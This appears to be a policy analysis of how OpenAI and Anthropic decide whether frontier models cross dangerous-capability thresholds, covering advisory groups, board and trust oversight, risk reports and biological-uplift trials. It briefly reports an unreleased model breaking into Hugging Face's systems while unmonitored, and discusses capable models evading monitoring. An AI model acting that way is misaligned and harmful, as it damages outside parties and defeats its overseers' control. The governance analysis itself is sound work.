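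The objection is that readers have to take the results on trust. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. Anthropic did much the same with its index, except that it borrowed the scale. Both companies have some incentive to make their progress look impressive, and outsiders cannot re-rate the tasks or see the records behind them.

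An outside investigation of Anthropic by METR gives some idea of how far such figures can be trusted. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which researchers used largely as an assistant while remaining in control. This is broadly consistent with the index, in which people and AI share most of the work and AI does none of it alone.

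METR's estimate doesn't confirm the 26%, though, because the share of work Claude leads doesn't directly determine how much faster research goes. If that work had taken up 26% of research time and now took none, while everything else continued at its old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speed-up also depends heavily on how much AI helps with the tasks that people still direct.

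Self-reports can be much further off. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while benchmark growth had roughly doubled. Productivity and benchmark growth measure different things, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about employees' impressions. In May, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. An index built from work records at least doesn't rely on people's guesses about their own productivity.

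Companies can also understate progress. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Readers cannot fully check METR's work either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made checking harder. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

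Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor measures such as the index. It also believes that other developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Evaluators with access to the records could rate a sample by hand and publish how often they agreed with Claude, without revealing what the work was. OpenAI's intern claim would be harder to check, even with full access. An evaluator could confirm every measurement in OpenAI's post and still not know whether the system had passed, because OpenAI does not specify in its definition how often an intern has to succeed or how much help it may have.

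## How OpenAI turns test results into a safety designation

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets out a written procedure for designating a model as High or Critical. OpenAI had no such procedure for announcing its research intern. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework to designate GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

OpenAI designates models High or Critical in only three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To track an area, the company must find that the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible in the same way without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also rated models on persuasion in 2023, but in 2025 it decided persuasion did not meet these criteria, so persuasion test results can no longer lead to either designation.

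### When a model enters the procedure

A model usually enters the procedure because OpenAI wants to deploy it. Every new frontier model enters, as does any update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. An existing model enters again if its conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer apply, for example because OpenAI publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

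*Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed OpenAI to testing models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 has no such fixed trigger. Under Version 2, OpenAI tests a partly trained model only if its own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

Such forecasts can be wrong. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The failure was in monitoring rather than in a formal determination, but OpenAI relies on the same kind of estimate to decide when to test a model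 in development.

### The Capabilities Report

OpenAI begins with Scalable Evaluations, automated tests that it can run on every covered model. The biological tests, for instance, cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. They also check whether the model can use tools directly, for example to order ingredients online. OpenAI compares the scores with indicative thresholds it set in advance, and puts the scores in a Capabilities Report along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

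OpenAI does not specify in version 2 which team writes this report. In the 2023 version, it assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to run the evaluations and report the results. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

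Both sides accept that different senior staff are now responsible for different subjects. Constantin argued that no single team therefore has a complete view, though Jain presumably does if everyone reports to her. The split should matter little for a finding in one area, because each area has its own threshold, but it could matter more for risks that cross areas. OpenAI warns in the framework that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might get around the company's monitoring, which would weaken its control over every other risk.

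### Why a score does not settle the finding

OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This judgment depends on both the scores and the quality of the tests. For example, if a model refused to answer a third of the questions in a biology test, its low score would be poor evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

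OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not necessarily mean it has.

Suppose that a test gives high scores to 90% of the models that have crossed a capability threshold and 20% of those that have not. If 10 models out of 100 have crossed it, 9 of them score high, but so do 18 others, so only a third of the high-scoring models have crossed the threshold. Of the 73 models with low scores, only one has. In this case, a low score is good evidence that a model is below the threshold, while a high score is mainly a reason to investigate further.

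A low score on the same test becomes less reassuring as models improve. If 50 of the 100 models have crossed the threshold, then 45 models get low scores, and 5 of those 45 have crossed it. A low score is now wrong one time in nine, compared with one in 73 before. A fixed pass mark would not reflect this change, but people judging all the evidence can take it into account.

Version 2 of the framework does not specify how sure the SAG must be that a model has, or has not, crossed a threshold. Two advisers could therefore accept every number in a Capabilities Report and reach opposite conclusions while both following the framework. OpenAI has since written that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, but version 2 has no general rule requiring this.

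### What the Safety Advisory Group can conclude

After reading the Capabilities Report, the SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence. If all the automated scores are below their indicative thresholds, OpenAI allows the SAG to clear the model without further work, but the SAG can still ask for what the company calls a deep dive. This might involve experts trying to draw out dangerous abilities, a study in a working laboratory, or an assessment by an outside evaluator.

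A model can receive a High designation, or avoid one, without any outsider having tested it. OpenAI promises to work with third parties only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may also ask an independent expert for an opinion on the evidence, but does not have to.

It is not entirely clear who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI writes that the SAG "determines" this, but also that the chief executive or a delegate makes "all final decisions". In a worked example from the 2023 framework, the SAG's chair accepts the evidence that a model is High in persuasion, and OpenAI's leadership then agrees with both the rating and the plan for protections. Version 2 has no such example. The most natural reading is that the SAG makes the finding and the chief executive can reject it, since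 the chief executive can reject the resulting safeguards.

### The Safeguards Report

If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report on whether its protections are good enough. The report lists the ways the harm could happen and matches each one to the protections against it. It also covers how well those protections work, how much risk remains and what OpenAI could not establish.

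OpenAI considers harm by malicious users separately from harm by a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions. In the first case, the company can argue that malicious users cannot get the model to use its dangerous ability, that OpenAI's monitoring would stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. In the second, it can argue that the model cannot act alone, reliably follows human values or instructions, works under effective oversight, or lacks the access needed to do damage.

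One of these arguments may be enough for a given route to harm. For example, a model that readily finds software flaws could qualify for release if OpenAI offered it only to security firms it had vetted, though the model would keep its High designation in cybersecurity.

The SAG reviews the report and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stricter conditions. OpenAI requires the SAG to be "confident" in the safeguards before it recommends deployment, which is a clearer standard than the one for the capability finding. But OpenAI also tells the SAG to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. The listed options do not include advising outright against a release, though the SAG could presumably propose conditions strict enough to have the same effect.

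### Who appoints and overrules whom

The chief executive, or a delegate, appoints the SAG's chair and members, and can reappoint members when their one-year terms end. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, which presumably includes settling disagreements. OpenAI expects different people to take turns as chair. The leadership is also responsible for funding the work the framework requires.

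The SAG's advice could therefore reflect the view of one person chosen by the chief executive, even if most members disagreed. The chief executive could also reject that advice or decide without consulting the SAG. A member who expected to displease the leadership would also know that the leadership decides on reappointments. The framework provides little protection for a member who refuses to soften a finding, though none of this shows that any member has softened one.

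Letting the chief executive decide makes one person clearly responsible for the outcome and keeps a slow or divided advisory group from holding up an urgent fix. However, OpenAI already has a fast track that lets the SAG consider emergencies quickly, and the leadership can act without the SAG even when there is no emergency.

Only the board can reverse the chief executive's decision, and he is one of its directors.

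### What the board learns without asking

The board's power to reverse a decision is useful only if the directors learn of the decision in time. When OpenAI launched the framework in 2023, it said in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily that the SAG would send all reports "concurrently to leadership and the board of directors". In version 2, OpenAI kept the board's power to reverse decisions but removed most of the arrangements for keeping the directors informed.

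| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The board receives appropriate documents without having to ask | The Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports |
| Regular reports | The Preparedness team reports to the SAG, leadership and board, monthly by default | None specified |
| The SAG's recommendations | The chair sends them to the leadership and shares them with the board | They go to the leadership |
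| Appointments to the SAG | The leadership consults the board | The leadership appoints alone |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations, on a schedule the SAG sets or on request | Third parties evaluate a model if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Reversing a decision | The board can | The board can |

OpenAI promised the board "visibility" into its processes in both the 2023 version of the framework and version 2, from 2025, but the earlier version also required the company to send the directors the documents. Under version 2, a committee that wants to question a finding may first have to find out that it exists. Directors may still get every report in practice, but the framework no longer entitles them to the reports.

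The promise of audits was also weaker than it looks in the table. In both worked examples in the 2023 version, an outside audit confirms that the safeguards are working, but only "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that in September 2024 OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee of the board that could delay a launch over safety concerns. In a document prepared for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the SSC's role as overseeing major model releases.

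The Safety and Security Committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits in those states, attached conditions to their approval. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee under the nonprofit rather than the for-profit company. It also requires a contract between the two that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions on safety and security.

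Under the same agreement, the SSC can require further protections for a model, or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. The committee can therefore stop a model that the SAG has cleared without having to show that the SAG's finding was wrong. For example, it could hold back a model just below the High threshold in biology because it was not satisfied with the tests.

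To protect the committee's independence, its chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit's. The chair may attend all of the for-profit's board and committee meetings and receives everything the for-profit's directors receive. This restores, for the chair at least, some of the automatic information sharing that OpenAI had removed from its framework. Zico Kolter was chair at the time of the restructuring. Neither state's published terms name the other members.

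Most of the nonprofit's directors also direct the for-profit. The California Attorney General's agreement requires them to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. They must take annual training on their separate duties to the two boards. The agreement also bound OpenAI to its plan to have a second director leave the for-profit's board within a year.

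The agreement suggests that the SSC already had more power than OpenAI's published framework described. It made the approval right "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, so the committee was apparently already approving some decisions by October 2025. Version 2 of the framework, published six months earlier, listed only the committee's powers to see processes, demand reports and review decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI still referred readers to that description for details of how it governs deployments.

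It is hard to know how far the approval right extends. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the right the most important change from OpenAI's original plan, which would have left the nonprofit without control of the company. But the statement also described the SSC's powers as "under-defined" and noted that part of their definition is apparently in a non-public board document from September 2024. The committee clearly has the power to halt a release. It is less clear whether it must approve a training run or a model's internal use, even though the Hugging Face incident showed that a model can cause harm before its release.

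Critics also doubted that the directors would use these powers. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, welcomed the SSC's authority to halt deployments. He was less impressed by the nonprofit's right to dismiss the for-profit's directors, because the two boards were identical apart from Kolter and the directors would have to dismiss themselves. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

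The conditions do give the two attorneys general a way to intervene. OpenAI must notify the California Attorney General before making any material change to the SSC's authority, and disputes over the agreement go to a San Francisco court. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general could in principle act if the committee failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons. However, they would first have to learn of the failure, and the California agreement does not require the SSC to publish its decisions.

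There appears to be no publicly known case in which the SSC delayed a launch or reversed a decision by the chief executive. The major pauses of 2026 are not clear examples. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but does not mention the committee. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presented the decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as the company's own. The SSC may have influenced these decisions in private, or the leadership may have acted before the committee needed to.

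### A framework due for replacement

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but version 2 was still in place when it designated Astra as Critical. Two weeks before that designation, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It wanted the new version to combine its safeguards for training and deployment. No version 3 appears to have followed by November 2026, so the formal chain from the SAG to the chief executive and the board is still the one from April 2025.

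The *Frontier Governance Framework* added to this chain. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what might invalidate that reasoning. The SSC oversees material changes to the document, and the board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

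OpenAI has also changed who can stop work in an emergency. Since the Hugging Face incident, automated monitors have alerted its safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't need a finding from the SAG or a decision from the chief executive, so they can act much faster than the formal procedure allows. A pause responds to what the model is doing at that moment and doesn't determine its capability level.

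By November 2026 OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before wider release. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now evaluates models and safeguards at every stage, including research, whereas under version 2 it had to test a model during development only if its own forecasts suggested a severe risk.

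The SAG's role in the new reviews is less certain. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas under version 2 the SAG reviews every deployment the framework covers. The looser wording may reflect the larger number of decisions, since the SAG could hardly examine every step in training. It could also mean some determinations that once went to the SAG no longer have to.

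## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the bodies that oversee the post

Anthropic's policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer rather than a standing advisory group like OpenAI's SAG. Anthropic has committed to having this officer since the policy's first version, in September 2023, according to GovAI. The officer shares the main decisions with the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### What the officer decides

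Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, the officer could make some decisions alone, such as ordering a full assessment of a model that had not met the usual triggers for one. If a model was assessed as just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. The officer also reviewed major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversaw the resources for carrying it out, and received staff reports of possible breaches.

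Most of these powers let the officer slow the company down or examine its work more closely. The officer needed the chief executive's agreement to clear a model or its safeguards. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the two could approve temporary substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some responses or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects.

Anthropic set no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the precautionary default in version 2.2 suggests that the stricter safeguards should have applied. A chief executive who could not persuade the officer had arguably not shown that the model was far enough below the threshold. On this reading, the officer could block a favourable finding but could not issue one alone.

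That power depended on the officer keeping the job, and Version 2.2 did not specify who appointed the officer, for how long, or who could dismiss them. The current version doesn't either. OpenAI at least gives the SAG's members one-year terms. Anthropic's officer had some control over how the policy was interpreted, because the company promised to follow the officer's or the chief executive's judgement wherever the policy was unintentionally ambiguous. It did not specify whose judgement would prevail if the two disagreed.

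### How a Capability Report became a verdict

A full assessment under version 2.2 had four parts. The testers had to identify the most likely and most damaging ways a model could cause harm, and argue that they had not overlooked any substantial risk. They had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that badly designed tests had not caused its failures. They had to try to draw out its abilities as a realistic attacker would. They also made informal forecasts of how much its results might improve before the next round of testing.

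Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. The Capability Report included recommendations on deployment as well as the findings. Version 2.2 did not name the team that wrote the report.

Anthropic promised to seek comments on the report from internal teams and outside experts, but mainly to improve its methods for later models. The exception was "high-stakes issues", on which the chief executive and the officer would "likely" ask for comments before deciding. Criticism of a routine report might therefore have changed the next model's tests without affecting the decision on the current one.

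The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to receive the decision, the report and any feedback before deployment. But Anthropic set no minimum notice period, so sending them the evening before a launch would have satisfied the rule.

Under the first version of the policy, the board was supposed to approve the evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this arrangement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. From then on, the directors saw the results but no longer approved the tests.

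The board kept the final say over changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust, but the two people who applied the thresholds also proposed how to word them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although people could easily think the company had bound itself.

### The officers and the lapses of 2024

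Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief technology officer, held the post until the policy update of October 2024. The website AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan then took over and that the company was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) already listed him as co-founder and chief science officer, so he took on the post alongside a senior research job. The policy does not name the officer, and there appears to be no public announcement of a change since Kaplan took over.

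At the time of the handover, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, in which it disclosed four lapses. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one area, the evaluations were not explicitly designed to establish a sixfold buffer that the policy mentioned.

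The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic used the time to improve its elicitation. The missing buffer was potentially more serious because it was supposed to leave a gap in effective compute between the tested models and the threshold. If the threshold is at six times a model's effective compute, a successor with four times as much as that model still falls short. If the threshold is actually at only three times, the successor can cross it before the next round of tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not predict this gap with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

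Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. This is plausible for models of that period, but the company was assessing itself. It responded to three of the lapses partly by changing the policy. It extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the rule on autonomy tasks, and replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to make informal forecasts. For the missing elicitation techniques, it began tracking the gaps systematically.

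Each change had a reasonable argument behind it. The three-month interval, for example, had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. But the officer both handles reports of breaches and helps propose new rules, and changing a rule can end a breach as effectively as complying with it.

Staff who suspected a breach could report it anonymously to the officer. Version 2.2 of the policy called for a way to escalate reports to a board member if they concerned the officer's own conduct. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives staff a choice of recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer.

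### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do before 2026

The trustees come from outside the company. The first five were:

- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the trust
- Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a development charity
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity
- Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, who is now a director of OpenAI

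Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and elect their own successors. They therefore depend on the other trustees for reappointment, whereas members of OpenAI's SAG depend on the leadership they advise.

The trust's main power is to appoint members of Anthropic's board. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it planned for the trustees' share of appointments to grow in stages until they chose a majority of the directors. That majority could in principle replace the chief executive or refuse to approve a change to the policy.

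The trust had much less power over a single determination. Version 2.2 gave it no vote and no right to order more tests or an outside review. If the trustees had read a Capability Report and thought the testers had missed a dangerous ability, they could have told the executives and the directors. If nobody had agreed, they could only have changed the board's membership, and the model could have been in use for months before new directors acted.

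### Risk Reports replace the ASL ladder

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of this system with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic explained that some models had approached its thresholds without clearly passing them, which made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and that the safeguards it had envisaged for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, for example, had judged that its own strictest security standard against model theft was "currently not possible".

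Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It still uses the term ASL-3 for safeguards already in place, but no longer defines fixed sets of safeguards for future models. As a result, crossing a threshold has fewer automatic consequences than it did under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

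The main document is now the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts draft the report, colleagues comment on it, and the chief executive and the officer then approve it. The same two people still make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

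The board and the trust learn of the decision "promptly" after the approval. Version 3.4 no longer includes version 2.2's guarantee that they will see the evidence before a deployment goes ahead.

Risk Reports are not timed to model releases. Each one covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could go without coverage for about seven months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

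Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. The table lists the changes that affect who decides, or what they decide about.

| Version | Effective | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to having an officer |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Expands the officer's duties, introduces Capability Reports and ends the board's advance approval of tests |
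| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a second weapons threshold and splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must protect against |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Introduces Risk Reports and the roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the trust powers over external review and a right to regular briefings |
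| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold and limits who must receive unredacted reports |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appears to be the latest as of November 2026. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic must now give unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version.

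### The trust's new powers

Since version 3.2 of the policy, the trust has been able to require an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, even when the policy would not otherwise require one. Anthropic must also get the trust's approval for the reviewers it selects, and must regularly brief the trustees on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

Trustees who doubt a verdict can now get a second opinion from someone the company did not choose on its own, but that opinion is not binding. Reviewers usually have 30 days to comment after they receive the report, and Anthropic can act without waiting for them. The company says it is working towards finishing external reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

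The trust has a veto in one situation. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to the risk other developers' models already create. If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The changelog does not list this rule among later additions, so it presumably dates from version 3.0.

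The rule covers the argument that is probably most tempting for a company in a race, because that argument can justify almost any release if competitors are careless enough. However, Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. The officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the decision may fall to one of the two people whose power the veto limits. The veto also does not apply if the executives conclude that a model is below a threshold, because then they don't need to compare Anthropic with its competitors.

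### What Anthropic certified about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, after its August Risk Report. The verdicts on the model appeared in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. In its summary of the card, Anthropic (2026) reports conclusions on three capability thresholds.

CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold for helping people with a basic technical background, but it covers only known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 because the model is broadly as capable as earlier models that it "conservatively" treated the same way. The designation is precautionary, like the one behind the ASL-3 activation for Claude Opus 4. In its summary for another September model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model had passed the CB-1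 threshold.

CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whose expertise such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the threshold. In expert testing, the model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers after relying on their abstracts. It also made errors that users without the relevant expertise missed. Anthropic still went beyond the basic safeguards and restricted access to some biology research capabilities.

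A model crosses the third threshold, for automated AI research and development (AI R&D), if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress reaches double its previous pace, plausibly because of automation, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

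Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had not crossed this threshold in either way. The model scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic would expect a model that could replace its researchers to score 85%. The evidence for this determination is unusually clear because readers can compare the score with a published mark, although Anthropic chose both the test and the mark.

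The finding on the pace of progress is harder to check. Anthropic had not observed a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Since July, the policy has required progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed significantly. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old rate and AI restored it, AI would have doubled the pace, but the model would still be below the threshold. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend does not show that runaway acceleration has begun. The margin may be small, since METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark growth, with a range that included two.

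A finding that a model is below the AI research threshold also rules out less than it did for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, when the threshold was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work. A model could now do all of that work and still be below the threshold.

The summary also rates alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways Anthropic did not intend. This rating judges overall danger, not just a capability level. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described this risk as very low for Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model. The August Risk Report raised the estimate to low after incidents in cybersecurity testing, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 did not raise it further.

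Version 3.4 is less clear than version 2.2 about who must approve such conclusions for a model released between Risk Reports, as Opus 5.5 was. It makes the officer responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions, but explicitly requires joint approval with the chief executive only for the reports themselves. The summary attributes the conclusions on Opus 5.5 to Anthropic as a whole, though the officer and the chief executive may well both have approved the release.

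Anthropic also used the findings on Opus 5.5 to clear two smaller models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that it too was below the higher thresholds. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Claude Haiku 5.5, and used only automated tests to assess that model's chemical and biological abilities. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake about Opus 5.5 could carry over to the other two. A weaker model can also be better at a particular task. On part of one biology test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

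## Decisions made when the evidence is unclear

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, although it is not fully confident that the model has. Such a decision can make sense even when a model is probably below the threshold, because adding unnecessary safeguards usually does much less harm than omitting necessary ones.

Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, L the expected loss if it has crossed and the developer does nothing, and C the cost of the safeguards. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. Adding safeguards costs C whether or not the model has crossed. A developer should therefore add them when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. If C is 1 and L is 20, the cutoff is 5%.

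This assumes that the safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only half of it, the cutoff doubles to 10%. If they work perfectly but cost 10 instead of 1, the cutoff rises to 50%.

"Cannot rule out" is therefore a different test from "has been shown". Suppose that a developer applies safeguards unless it is at least 95% sure that a model has not crossed a threshold, and announces a crossing only if it is at least 95% sure that the model has. A model with a 30% chance of having crossed would need the safeguards, but the developer would not announce a crossing.

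Neither version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework assigns numbers to p, L or C. The formula explains why a developer might act on weak evidence, but outsiders can't use it to check a particular decision.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 activation

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3, but the company thought that a model in the near future might. It therefore started work on the safeguards in advance, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

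The company's Frontier Red Team tested several versions of each model and wrote the Capability Report. A second internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised it. The report included the highest score any version had achieved, even if the company had abandoned that version. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

Anthropic divides its tests into two types. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can conclude that the model is below a threshold. If a model does well on a rule-in test, that is evidence that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

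The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%.

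Anthropic compared these averages as ratios. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out ASL-3.

That caution was reasonable because the ratio was imprecise. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both the 25% and the 63%. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5%, the uplift would have been 2.8. The trial also could not have produced an uplift of 5, because with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have been only 4 times as good. So although the trial could help to clear the model, it could not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

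Other tests gave conflicting results.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
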